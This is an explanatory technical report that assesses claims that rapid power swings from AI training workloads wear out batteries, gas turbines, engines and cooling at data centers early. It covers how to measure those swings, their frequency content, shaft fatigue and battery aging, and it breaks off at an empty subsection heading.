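# Early failure of batteries, generators, turbines and cooling at AI data centers in 2026: how to judge it, price it and prevent it

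## What was reported in August 2026, and how an AI data center is powered

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs and can draw as much electricity as a city. Their power draw can also be very unsteady. While a large model is being trained, the chips go from full power to near idle and back every few seconds, nearly all at the same moment. A fast rise or fall in power draw caused by the computing work is called a load swing. The industry has known about load swings since 2023, when the first very large training clusters came online, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

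More recently, Naureen S. Malik (2026) reported in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, published by Bloomberg on 6 August 2026, that rapid swings in power demand were breaking batteries, generators and cooling equipment, or wearing them out "far sooner than expected". The article also reports cracked gas turbines. This report uses "premature failure" to mean breakage or wear that forces repair or replacement well before the end of the equipment's rated life. Malik claims both that premature failures are happening at AI data centers and that load swings are causing them. The evidence for the first claim is better.

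### Who said so

Malik interviewed more than 36 specialists in electric power, some American and some European. They came from utilities, grid operators, regulators, insurers, investors, companies that supply power and companies that develop data centers. Almost all of them said the physical stress on the facilities was evident. Malik named eleven of them, but only two of those described equipment that had already failed. Andrew Cunningham, who runs the hydrogen supplier GeoPura, said turbines had cracked at small data centers in the UK. Amber Villegas-Williamson of the Uptime Institute, which advises on data-center reliability, said early replacement of smoothing batteries was a problem around the world.

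The remaining accounts of breakage come from people Malik does not name. Several reported broken cranks in small gas engines, and one reported cracked turbines at Colossus, the AI company xAI's site in Memphis. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to Bloomberg. Cooling failures have the least support. The article's opening sentence mentions them, but nobody in the article describes a cooling system that failed.

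Interviews like these are good evidence that a problem exists. If an engineer has stood beside a cracked turbine, the crack is a fact, whoever pays the engineer, and similar accounts from people in such different lines of business add some support. But interviews with three dozen people can't establish how often turbines crack, because they don't give the total number running at AI data centers, and two people may well be repeating the same story. The interviews also can't establish the cause. Turbines crack at power stations that have never supplied a data center, because of casting flaws, overheating or skipped maintenance, and small engines that run day and night at a hurriedly built site can break for equally ordinary reasons. To attribute a crack to load swings, an investigator would need the part, its running hours and a record of the load it carried, and the article provides none of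 these for any of the failures.

A good share of the named witnesses also earn money from the problem. Mainspring Energy works on microgrids (small local power systems) for data centers, Heron Power Electronics is developing equipment to manage the fluctuations, Terraflow Energy develops energy storage, and GeoPura supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth the power. The witness from Schneider Electric manages a product range there. This doesn't make them wrong, and a company that sells remedies probably visits more troubled sites than anyone else. But because troubled sites are the ones that call it in, its impression of how common the trouble is will be skewed.

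Testimony from the operators' side deserves more weight, since an operator gains little by advertising its difficulties. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes large power swings that keep growing. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the problem keeps people at cloud companies awake. It also gives the smoothing features in some newer NVIDIA racks a service life of one to two years, though Oracle was explaining why it preferred its own software. The swings are therefore about as well documented as anything in this field, but the public evidence that they damage turbines, engines and cooling still relies heavily on Malik's interviews.

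### What happened to the story afterwards

One of Malik's examples changed within a week. Chris James is the chief executive of Joulent, which is developing a 2.67-gigawatt AI campus in West Texas with the oil company Chevron. In Fortune's version of 6 August, James said the schedule included extra engineering time so that the site could reach the 99.999% reliability Microsoft required, or about five minutes of outage a year. He said this moved the start of power delivery from 2027 to 2028. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, ran the article on 13 August and replaced the mention of Microsoft's requirement with a "subsequent statement" from James. It said that load, generation, storage, controls and grid connection all affect one another and that developers should plan them together. This version kept the extra engineering time and the 2028 date, and it carried no correction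 note.

The dates are roughly correct. Fortune (2026) wrote in April that the Chevron plant could start "as early as late 2027", and Fortune's *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (2026) gave 2028 in August, with output growing through 2031. A move from late 2027 into 2028 may be a delay of a few months. No equipment failed in West Texas, because the plant did not exist yet. The example shows a developer allowing more time for engineering. James also has an interest of his own, as Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) identifies Joulent as the power development arm of an investment firm, Engine No. 1.

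Second-hand versions tend to state the claims more firmly than the original article. 董's *AI数据中心用电新难题*, a summary for Chinese readers, has James say that the new date was precisely a response to power fluctuations, but neither English copy contains that statement. The OECD's incident monitor logged the story as an AI incident with realized harm. Its entry, *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), is labeled "AI generated" and adds no evidence of its own, so it is not a source independent of Malik.

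### From the grid to the chip, and the heat back out

Data centers get electricity from the public grid, from on-site generation (turbines or engines at the data center), or from both. On-site generation appeals to developers largely because grids expand slowly. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts typical data center construction at 18 to 36 months and the corresponding grid timeline at 5 to 10 years. The West Texas plant is an extreme case, since it will operate independently of the Texas grid (JPT, *Chevron Strikes Deal With Microsoft To Power AI for 20 Years*). Many developers now pair on-site plants with large battery storage systems that can absorb and release power continuously. *Data centers are finding a surprising way to deploy batteries* (Chediak and Ma, 2026) cites a count of 4.9 gigawatts of announced storage alongside on-site fossil generation.

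*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route of power from the utility to the chip. Utility power arrives at about 13,800 volts. Transformers then lower the voltage, to about 480 volts in the layout that Song and colleagues map. The power next passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose electronics and batteries carry the load for a few minutes when incoming power fails. Distribution units then divide it among the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. Up to this point the power is alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A power supply at the rack converts it to direct current at about 48 volts, a converter on the server tray lowers that to about 12 volts, and a regulator next to the chip lowers it to roughly one volt.

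This layout is changing. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts needs about 2,100 amperes at 48 volts, which requires thick copper, but only 125 amperes at 800 volts. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a move to higher-voltage direct current, first inside the rack and then throughout the building, and notes that batteries in individual racks can replace the central UPS. Anyone assessing a site therefore has to find out which layout it has, because the batteries may be in the racks rather than in a central UPS.

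Wear depends on how far up this chain a load swing travels. Jensen and colleagues explain that the regulating circuits near the chip absorb swings shorter than about a thousandth of a second. A conventional UPS stores energy for a supply failure and is not designed to smooth swings that last for seconds. So unless someone has added equipment to smooth it, a one-second swing at the chips also reaches the transformer and the generator.

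Swings in an AI load make power converters less efficient, so more power is lost as heat. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) uses measured efficiency curves of commercial converters to compare a steady load with one that has the same average but alternates between 5 kilowatts and 510 watts once a second, with equal time at each level. From the rack's input to the chip, efficiency was 90.96% with the steady load and 89.45% with the swings. For the same power delivered to the chips, that difference means nearly a fifth more heat in the converters.

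Nearly all the electricity that reaches the chips becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove from the building as fast as the chips produce it. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through a metal plate on top of each chip and carries the heat to a heat exchanger. There the heat passes into a second loop of water, which runs to chillers, cooling towers or large fan-cooled radiators outdoors. Older designs blow air over the chips instead. The pumps and fans are electric, so the cooling system draws on the same power supply as the chips. Heat moves through the cooling system far more slowly than current moves through a cable, because the metal and water have to warm up first.

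### Power, energy and frequency

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, in megawatts (MW), and energy is the amount it has used, in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws 1,000 MW for an hour uses 1,000 MWh. A brief load swing may involve enormous power but very little energy. Electricity bills and annual forecasts mostly use energy and peak power, and Song and colleagues argue that those figures are not enough to describe how an AI data center affects the system around it.

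A power system stores very little electricity in its wires, so generation has to match demand every fraction of a second. A mismatch changes the grid frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, measured in hertz. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* gives the standard frequency as 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe and Asia. In the US, the frequency has to stay between 59.9 and 60.1 hertz, according to the figures Jensen and colleagues use.

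Frequency changes with demand because most generators are heavy spinning machines, and their speed sets the frequency. When demand jumps, the turbine keeps delivering the same mechanical power for a moment, and the extra electricity comes from the spinning rotor's energy. The rotor slows down and the frequency falls with it. A controller then opens the fuel valve and the machine recovers. When demand drops, the reverse happens and the rotor speeds up.

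This works well for changes that take minutes. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, according to Jensen and colleagues, and NVIDIA gives a range of one to 90 minutes for generation to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Even at 20 MW a minute, 25 such turbines would need a minute to follow a change of 500 MW. If the load drops back a second later, the turbines can't catch up, and their rotors and shafts absorb the difference each time this happens. Hundreds of machines share that difference on a large grid, but an isolated site may have only a handful.

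### Why the chips rise and fall together

The power use of individual jobs also varies in ordinary data centers, but the variations cancel out. These centers run tens or hundreds of millions of separate jobs, as Jensen and colleagues point out, and scheduling software staggers the starts, so total power changes gradually over minutes or hours.

Training a large model is a single job shared by all the GPUs. Each GPU works through its own portion of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The GPUs then exchange results so that they all start the next step from the same updated model, and none can continue until the exchange is finished. Choukse and colleagues attribute the power swings to this alternation, because calculating takes much more power than communicating. The GPUs also pause together at checkpoints, when the system saves a copy of the model, and when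 a fault stalls the job.

Jensen and colleagues put the draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs at perhaps 35 MW while the chips calculate and 7 MW while they communicate, or 700 and 140 watts per chip. If each chip spent half its time at each level and switched independently of the others, the total would average 21 MW with a typical deviation of about 0.06 MW, or 0.3%, because the deviation of a sum of independent loads grows only with the square root of their number. If the chips switched in lockstep, the deviation would be 14 MW, or 67% of the average. Adding more chips would reduce the percentage deviation if they switched independently, but not if they switched in lockstep.

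Households sometimes cause similar swings in power demand. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes how British demand rose by about a gigawatt at half-time in the EURO 2020 football match between England and Germany, because so many viewers put the kettle on. A training job's demand swings every few seconds.

Accounts of the problem mix up how long a drop in power takes with how often the drops repeat. Malik writes of GPUs that power up and down "on a millisecond basis", which is right for the drop itself. The interval between drops is far longer, ranging from one second to tens of seconds in the measurements that *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites.

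Two conditions limit how far this applies. First, one job has to occupy most of the site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) ties the large site-wide swings to times when a considerable majority of the GPUs work on a single training job. Second, the job has to be training. Uptime Institute says that inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, does not create similar patterns, whereas Joshi and colleagues name both training and inference as causes of swings. Both are probably right, but at different scales. Power at a single rack can swing while it answers requests, but across thousands of racks answering unrelated requests the swings average out, as they do in an ordinary data center. The damage that Malik describes is therefore much less likely at a site that only serves users.

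### The example campus

The example campus used for calculations is a 1 GW site whose draw alternates between 500 MW and 1,000 MW, with one second at each level. Shannon Miller, the founder of Mainspring, described a similar pattern to Malik. Miller compared a gigawatt site to Boston and said that half of the load can disappear and return every few seconds.

| Example campus | Value |
|---|---|
| Draw | 500 MW and 1,000 MW in turn, one second each |
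| Average draw | 750 MW |
| Full cycle | 2 seconds, or 0.5 hertz |
| Full cycles | 43,200 a day, about 15.8 million a year |
| Energy used | 18,000 MWh a day |
| Energy above the average in each high second | 0.069 MWh (69 kWh) |

The last row shows that smoothing a load can take a lot of power but little energy. Ignoring losses, a battery could flatten this load completely by supplying 69 kWh in each high second, about what an electric car's battery holds, and taking it back in the next low second. But it would have to discharge and charge at 250 MW, switching between the two every second. The 0.5 hertz in the table is how often the load cycles, which is separate from the 60 hertz frequency of the current.

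An even split is a simplification, since calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each training cycle according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) makes the same simplification by including a square wave like this among its three representative load shapes, which are idealized because real-world data was lacking.

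The example is mild in two respects. The campus sheds half its load, while large clusters can shed 80% to 95%, according to Jensen and colleagues. The example also leaves out overshoot, although Drew Baglino of Heron Power told Malik that a 1 GW site may use 1.5 GW for a split second. But the size of the swing, 500 MW, is severe. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* uses a swing of 667 watts per GPU for the NVIDIA H100, a widely used training chip. At that rate, a 500 MW swing would take about 750,000 GPUs working in step, and the largest cluster in the paper's illustration has 100,000. Newer chips draw more power, so fewer would be needed, but the example still assumes a very large site with no smoothing, running one job without a break.

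The row that counts cycles bears most directly on wear. Fatigue is damage that builds up in a material through repeated stresses that would each be harmless alone, as when a paper clip survives one bend but breaks after twenty. A generator that starts and stops once a day goes through 365 such cycles in a year, and the example campus would put it through 15.8 million. The damage also depends on the size of each stress. Metal can tolerate an almost unlimited number of small enough stresses, but a modest increase in the stress of each cycle can shorten its life a great deal. Judging wear from the cycle count therefore requires calculating or measuring the stress that a given swing causes in a given part. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for turbine shafts, which uses the variation in electrical output that each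 generator can tolerate to calculate how much fluctuation a data center may be allowed.

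## Measuring how a data center's power draw swings

Calculating the stress on a shaft or the wear on a battery requires a record of how the site's power draw varies, and ordinary electricity metering is too coarse to provide one. Utilities compare planned with actual power over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues, and at that resolution the example campus appears to draw a steady 750 MW. Even a meter that reports one-second averages can miss the swing completely. It shows 500 MW and 1,000 MW in turn if its one-second intervals begin when the load changes, but a constant 750 MW if they begin half a second later, because each interval then covers half a second at each level.

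Computer models of data centers often fail to represent moment-to-moment behavior too. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, evaluated more than 33 gigawatts of operating US data centers. It judged about three quarters of their load models inadequate for representing this behavior, Malik reports.

### Size, ramp rate, repetition rate and frequency content

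Four numbers describe a load swing well enough to estimate wear. The first is the size of the swing, which is the difference between the highest and lowest power within a short window. Texas's grid operator has proposed a sliding window of five seconds, according to Hossain and colleagues. On the example campus, every five-second window contains both the high and low power levels, so the size is always 500 MW.

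The ramp rate is how fast the power changes, in megawatts per second. The measured value depends heavily on the interval between readings. If the campus takes 100 milliseconds to go from one level to the other, it ramps at 5,000 MW per second, but an engineer with one reading per second would calculate 500. A quoted ramp rate therefore means little without its interval. Dividing the ramp rate by the site's rated power makes sites of different sizes comparable.

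The repetition rate is how often the pattern recurs, which is 0.5 hertz for the example campus. It determines the number of stress cycles.

Any repeating pattern, however jagged, is the sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Its frequency content is the size of each of those waves, which can be calculated with a Fourier transform. Engineers give the size as an amplitude, measured from the middle of the wave to its peak. Turbines, shafts and power lines respond much more strongly at some frequencies than at others, so a small wave at a frequency they respond to strongly can do more harm than a large wave at another frequency.

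The sine waves that make up a repeating pattern are called its harmonics, but in utility documents the word usually means multiples of the grid's own 60 hertz, which appear when electronic equipment distorts the current. Eubanks (2025), in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*, told Missouri's utility regulator that NERC's July 2025 white paper on large loads ranked harmonics and voltage fluctuations as a low-priority risk to the main grid. That ranking does not mean load swings are low-risk, because the white paper covers forced oscillations separately. In another paper, NERC rates the power fluctuations of AI training as a "high likelihood, high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

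### What happens to power during one training step

In the calculating part of a training step, each GPU runs its data through the model to make predictions (the forward pass), then calculates corrections to the model, called gradients (the backward pass). Both passes keep the chip's arithmetic units almost fully busy, and the chip draws close to its thermal design power, which is the power it can sustain and the cooling can remove.

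The exchange that follows is called an all-reduce. The arithmetic units are mostly inactive while the network combines the gradients, and Choukse and colleagues found that a GPU's power draw can fall close to its idle level. The power draw jumps back up when the next forward pass starts.

Programmers can shorten the dip in power by sending the first gradients while the GPU is still calculating the rest, but most jobs still pause significantly at the end of each step. Training methods that let GPUs continue without waiting for one another would avoid this pause, although they can make the model less accurate.

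Choukse and colleagues point out that power drops because several computing tasks have ended, not because a communication task has begun. The communication task may start at a different time from the drop, so the GPUs' activity counters are a better guide than its start time for matching a power record with the job's software logs.

Checkpoints are less frequent, but they also leave the computing units idle or nearly idle. Starting a job causes a large rise in power draw, up to 70% of the site's power rating according to Hossain and colleagues. A fault can cause a large drop without warning. Starts and faults add very few cycles to the millions of ordinary steps in a year, but they can produce the steepest ramps, so a recording that covers only smooth running will miss them.

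### Where to measure and how fast to sample

A recorder has to take more than two samples per cycle of the fastest variation it is meant to detect. Choukse and colleagues put the natural twisting frequencies of turbine-generator shafts between about 7 hertz and more than 100. A thousand samples a second would cover that range with some margin. Sampling too slowly can also make a swinging load look steady. On the example campus, a recorder that took one reading every two seconds might read 1,000 MW every time.

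Some meters understate fast power swings because they average power over each full cycle of the alternating current, which lasts a sixtieth of a second in North America. They understate the size of a 22.5 hertz swing by about a fifth and a 55 hertz swing by about nine tenths. Storing the raw voltage and current and calculating power from them afterwards is safer.

The length of the recording matters too. A one-second stretch can only distinguish frequencies that are about 1 hertz apart, and it can't show a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds. Hossain and colleagues describe a method that the Long Island Power Authority has proposed for 5 to 55 hertz. It analyzes one second at a time, adds the results for each pair of neighboring 1 hertz bands and averages the sums over 10 seconds. Adding neighboring bands helps to catch a variation that falls between them, such as one at 22.5 hertz. For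 the slow part of the pattern, an engineer needs a separate analysis of several minutes of data.

Built-in chip sensors give power readings every 1 to 100 milliseconds, but Choukse and colleagues consider only those near the 100-millisecond end reliable. Readings 100 milliseconds apart cannot show power swings faster than 5 hertz. For one experiment, the team processed GPU data every millisecond, which used considerable processor capacity. Oracle has built a millisecond-scale signal, but it tracks GPU activity and would need calibration to give watts.

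*EasyRider* (Jensen et al.) reports that existing rack monitoring may take up to a second to register a sudden change in power, which is half of the example campus's cycle. Dedicated fast recorders on a few racks are therefore more useful than slow readings from every rack.

The building's main supply is the best single place to measure, because the draw there includes all the racks, the cooling and the losses. It is also the first point where the draw matters to the utility. According to Eubanks, Evergy, a utility in Missouri and Kansas, recently revised its connection rules to require high-speed monitoring devices at large customers' sites.

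The power swings at a generator can be quite different from those in the building's draw. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) estimates that a generator on a weak grid can take two to three times as much of a data center's fluctuation as the same machine on a strong grid. If the swings match a frequency at which the generator naturally oscillates against the grid, typically 0.5 to 2 hertz, the oscillation can grow by up to 50%. The example campus's swings are at the lower edge of that range. Siemens Energy sells equipment that suppresses such fluctuations, so these figures are worth checking by measuring power at the generator's terminals. Where that isn't possible, Hossain and colleagues' method uses a network model to calculate each generator's share of a change in load. At an isolated site, the on-site generators take the whole swing unless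 batteries absorb some of it.

All these recorders need synchronized clocks, and they should store voltage as well as power. Jensen and colleagues recount that in July 2024 a transmission line fault led 1.5 gigawatts of data centers in Northern Virginia to disconnect simultaneously. The voltage record would show that this disturbance began on the grid, whereas in a record of power alone it would look like an enormous load swing.

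### What the published measurements show

Choukse and colleagues published a power trace from a large training job on racks of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Most of the variation in power lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second.

Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment with what appears to be the same trace. They found that its deepest dips come about 22 seconds apart, which produces a prominent peak near 0.045 hertz, well below the range that Choukse and colleagues emphasize. Both descriptions can be right, since the trace combines deep, infrequent dips with shallower, faster ones. Anyone counting cycles who multiplied the depth of the deepest dips by the frequency of the fastest would considerably overstate the wear.

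*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public figure for ramp rate. In its trace for a 40 MW cluster, again derived from a training job on H100 chips, the steepest change was a drop of 193.7 MW per second when a fault stopped the job. At that rate the cluster would go from full power to zero in about 0.2 seconds. Even a leading 200 MW gas turbine changes its output nearly 400 times more slowly.

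Siemens Energy takes its load profile for whole facilities from NERC's July 2025 white paper. In that profile, the load moves between an idle level of about 40% and full power, and back, within fractions of a second. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) is less specific in its 2026 work on large loads, where it describes data centers and similar facilities as able to ramp up or down within seconds.

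All these detailed traces come from training. Published work on inference relies mostly on models. Haggi and Morankar (2026), in *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, simulate a data center's load second by second, with separate components for training, inference, cooling and electrical losses, and add random bursts and spikes. The simulation is useful for sizing batteries, but it can't show whether real inference causes rapid swings, because the modelers chose the bursts and a model with one value per second can't represent swings faster than 0.5 hertz. An operator whose site mainly runs inference will have to measure that site's power swings directly.

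### Can half of a gigawatt site flicker every few seconds?

Shannon Miller's claim to Malik covers both the depth and the timing of the swing. The depth is realistic, since NERC's profile shows a facility shedding 60% of its load, and Jensen and colleagues show a rack losing 80%.

As a rough calculation, if GPU power falls by 80% and everything else, including the cooling, stays constant, the GPUs must account for at least 62.5% of the site's draw for it to fall by half. Choukse and colleagues put the GPUs' share at more than half of the power allotted to a server with NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips. If the share were half for the whole site, the draw would fall by 40%. Other parts of the server also use less power during a pause, so a fall of one half is near the upper end of what to expect from a site where one job occupies nearly all the machines.

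The timing in Miller's description is right for many jobs, though the deepest dips may be 20 seconds or more apart. The size of the swings is less certain. Choukse and colleagues mention swings of tens of megawatts in a single data center and hundreds at the largest scale. The cluster in the ramp-rate trace is 40 MW, so a 500 MW swing is an extrapolation by a factor of more than ten. There is no obvious physical reason it couldn't happen if the chips stay in step, but Miller's description is best treated as a credible worst case for a site with no smoothing. It can hold at the chip, the rack and the site's main supply, but at the terminals of a single generator it holds only where few generators share the load.

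### Can a site draw 1.5 times its design capacity?

Drew Baglino's claim concerns a spike that lasts only a split second, and such spikes do occur. According to Choukse and colleagues, GPUs may exceed their thermal design power for about 50 milliseconds as long as their average over a full second stays within it. They saw these peaks in their tests each time the workload rose. On the GB200, the lowest limit an operator can set for the peaks is 1.1 times the thermal design power. Choukse and colleagues don't report a peak of 1.5 times, but their account doesn't rule one out for a single chip.

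The claim is much stronger for a whole site. If GPUs draw 600 MW of a site's 1,000 MW and nothing else changes, they would have to draw 1,100 MW, or 1.8 times their normal maximum, to raise the total to 1,500 MW. Nearly all of them would have to spike within the same 50 milliseconds. The spike would also have to pass through the racks' power supplies, and Choukse and colleagues say designers usually prevent this, although it depends on the system.

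The energy involved is small enough to make that practical. An extra 500 MW for 50 milliseconds is about 7 kilowatt-hours across the campus. NVIDIA's GB300 racks already use capacitors, which store a little energy and release it very quickly, to cover disturbances of up to 60 milliseconds, according to Jensen and colleagues.

So Baglino's figure is plausible at the chip and possible at the input of a poorly buffered rack. It is unlikely at the building's main supply, and only a measurement there would make it convincing. One-second data can't provide that measurement, because 50 milliseconds at 1.5 gigawatts followed by 950 milliseconds at 1 gigawatt averages 1.025 gigawatts, which looks like a small metering error.

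### Why a slow swing can excite a fast vibration

The example campus changes its power level once a second, and a turbine shaft may naturally twist back and forth 20 times a second or more. The campus can still set the shaft twisting if each change in power is sudden. In the same way, a bell tapped once every two seconds rings at its own pitch, hundreds of times a second, because each tap is sudden. Pressing the bell slowly with a palm makes no sound, however often one does it.

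The same thing is true of power. A square wave with an equal time at each level is the sum of sine waves at odd multiples of its repetition rate. If A is the full swing from bottom to top and n is the multiple, the amplitude of each wave is

2A / (πn), for n = 1, 3, 5 and so on.

When A is 500 MW, the first wave has an amplitude of 318 MW at 0.5 hertz. The wave at 45 times that frequency, 22.5 hertz, has an amplitude of 318 divided by 45, or about 7 MW.

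Power draw can't change instantly. If each change is a straight ramp that lasts τ seconds, the size of each wave is multiplied by |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|, where f is the wave's frequency in hertz. For a 100-millisecond ramp, the factor at 22.5 hertz is 0.10, which leaves about 0.7 MW.

| Frequency | Instant change | 10 ms ramp | 100 ms ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 318 MW | 318 MW | 317 MW |
| 1.5 Hz | 106 MW | 106 MW | 102 MW |
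| 5.5 Hz | 29 MW | 29 MW | 17 MW |
| 22.5 Hz | 7.1 MW | 6.5 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 54.5 Hz | 2.9 MW | 1.7 MW | 0.2 MW |

The ramp barely changes the slow waves but changes the 22.5 hertz wave by a factor of ten. An engineer worried about shafts therefore needs to know the ramp's duration at least as accurately as the size of the swing. The 0.7 MW figure is also sensitive to small changes in that duration. A ramp of 89 milliseconds would cancel the 22.5 hertz wave, and one of 111 milliseconds would raise it to 0.9 MW. Since real ramps vary, about 1 MW is a more sensible allowance.

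One measurement supports the 100 millisecond figure. The drop that Jensen and colleagues measured on the 40 MW cluster was equivalent to 4.8 times the cluster's capacity per second. At the same relative rate, a gigawatt campus would drop 500 MW in about 103 milliseconds. But that rate comes from a single fault on one cluster, and individual GPUs change power within a few milliseconds, so a range of 10 to 100 milliseconds seems fair until someone has measured the site. Across that range, the 22.5 hertz wave varies between 6.5 MW and less than 1 MW.

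Seven megawatts is under 1% of the campus's average draw, but a shaft can build up a large vibration from small pushes repeated at its natural frequency. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues report, the Long Island Power Authority has proposed a limit of 3.5 MW for large loads in this frequency range. Siemens Energy also warns that any abrupt change in load contains components between 5 and 55 hertz, and that the same change adds very little twisting force if it is spread over a slow ramp.

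Real training steps also rarely split evenly between high and low power. If the campus spent 70% of each cycle at 1,000 MW, the 0.5 hertz wave would shrink to 257 MW, but a 151 MW wave would appear at 1 hertz, where an even split produces none. A recording of the actual power draw shows these waves directly, so there is no need to assume a square wave once one is available.

### What imperfect synchronization changes

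The calculation so far assumes that every GPU changes power at exactly the same moment. In practice, some finish their work slightly before others, so the site's total power changes more gradually than any one GPU's.

If the switching times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ seconds, each wave's size is multiplied by exp(−2π²f²σ²), where f is its frequency in hertz. If each change is otherwise instant, a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds cuts the 22.5 hertz wave from 7.1 to 2.6 MW, and 20 milliseconds cuts it to 0.13 MW, or by 98%. The main wave at 0.5 hertz loses only 0.2% even at 20 milliseconds. A slight lack of synchronization therefore protects well against fast shaft vibrations but hardly at all against the slow swing that batteries and engine controls have to follow.

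Each GPU stops calculating when it finishes its own share of the work, but all of them wait for the same exchange before resuming. Power therefore probably rises more sharply than it falls in each cycle, so the rise and fall are worth measuring separately.

Variation in step length also shifts the frequencies at which power swings. If the length of a step varies by 1%, the repetition rate moves by only 0.005 hertz, but its 45th multiple moves 45 times as much, from 22.5 to about 22.7 hertz. This makes the job less likely to push a shaft steadily at its natural frequency, but more likely to pass through that frequency at some point. Choukse and colleagues note that the frequencies also shift as workloads change. A clean recording from one job is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a site that changes its model, its software or the number of GPUs in a job needs a new recording.

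## Judging whether batteries will wear out early

Operators often install batteries to absorb load swings, so these batteries take the strain first. Malik, citing the Uptime Institute and others who work with operators, reports that some have needed replacing "within months or even weeks". That would be very early, since large storage batteries usually come with warranties of ten years or more.

Malik doesn't say what chemistry or capacity the batteries had, how much of the swing they absorbed, how many operators replaced one, or why. A battery may have lost capacity, overheated and shut itself off, or been half empty each time an outage came. An operator might also have replaced a sound battery because it had used up the cycles its warranty allowed.

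A year earlier, the Uptime Institute was less alarmed. In *Electrical considerations with large AI compute*, Bizo (2025) reported that big equipment makers generally agreed that modern power equipment should cope with AI power fluctuations within its rated load. Bizo was concerned about repeated overload. A rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips is rated for a maximum of 132 kilowatts, but in the worst case it can exceed that by up to 20% for an instant. This could happen millions of times a year, and manufacturers don't test components for such repeated overloads. Bizo warned that some of these overloads might reach the batteries, but gave no example of this happening.

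### Is there a fire risk too?

Wear and fire are separate problems. A worn battery stores less energy or delivers less power. Battery fires usually involve thermal runaway, in which a damaged or overheated cell generates heat faster than it can lose it and triggers the same reaction in neighboring cells. Google, which uses lithium-ion backup batteries in its data centers, describes such fires as rare but extremely difficult to put out.

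Malik reports no battery fire, but does cite a remark by Jennifer Scanlon, who runs the testing company UL Solutions, that cracked or worn devices can cause arc flashes (current jumping between conductors), which could damage AI chips. An article in Data Centre Solutions argues that repeated surges add a risk of thermal runaway in lithium-ion batteries. But that article promotes nickel-zinc batteries, which compete with lithium-ion, and it explains how surges could cause thermal runaway without citing a case where they did.

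According to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, incidents recorded in the Energy Incident Register are rising fast. But operators also built many data centers over the same period, and the total doesn't show what started each fire. No public account from 2026 seems to trace a battery fire to load swings. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that lithium iron phosphate (LFP) dominates new installations because of its safety and long cycle life, while the risk of thermal runaway has limited the use of nickel-based cells at the largest sites.

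### How battery cells age

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium ions from one electrode to the other. A thin film on the negative electrode slowly thickens and traps lithium, which the cell can no longer use. This process, called calendar aging, happens even in an idle battery and is faster when the battery is hot or nearly full.

Cycle aging comes from use. The electrode particles swell and shrink as lithium enters and leaves them, which cracks the film and exposes fresh surface where more film forms. A deep cycle strains the particles more than a shallow one. High current also heats the cell, and charging too fast, especially in the cold, can leave metallic lithium on the electrode.

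Lead-acid cells need to be kept fully charged, unlike lithium-ion cells, which last longest at a moderate charge. Discharging turns material on both plates into lead sulfate, and charging turns it back. If the cell stays partly discharged for long, the sulfate hardens into crystals that charging no longer converts. Heat and time also corrode the metal grid in the positive plates, and frequent cycling loosens the material on those plates.

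A bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2024) lists heat and over-cycling among the causes of early UPS battery failure. It gives the example of a site that installs a larger UPS without upgrading the air conditioning, so the battery overheats. Builders rushing to finish an AI data center could easily make the same mistake, and the batteries would then fail early even under a steady load.

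Batteries can lose as much capacity from the passage of time as from use. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models an LFP battery system at a data center and finds that it has lost 12% of its capacity by the time it is replaced. Calendar aging accounts for 51% of that loss and cycling for 49%.

The effect of a current on a battery depends on the battery's capacity, so engineers express current as a C-rate. A rate of 1C would empty a full battery in one hour, 3C in 20 minutes and 0.5C in two hours.

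### Backup batteries and batteries built for constant use

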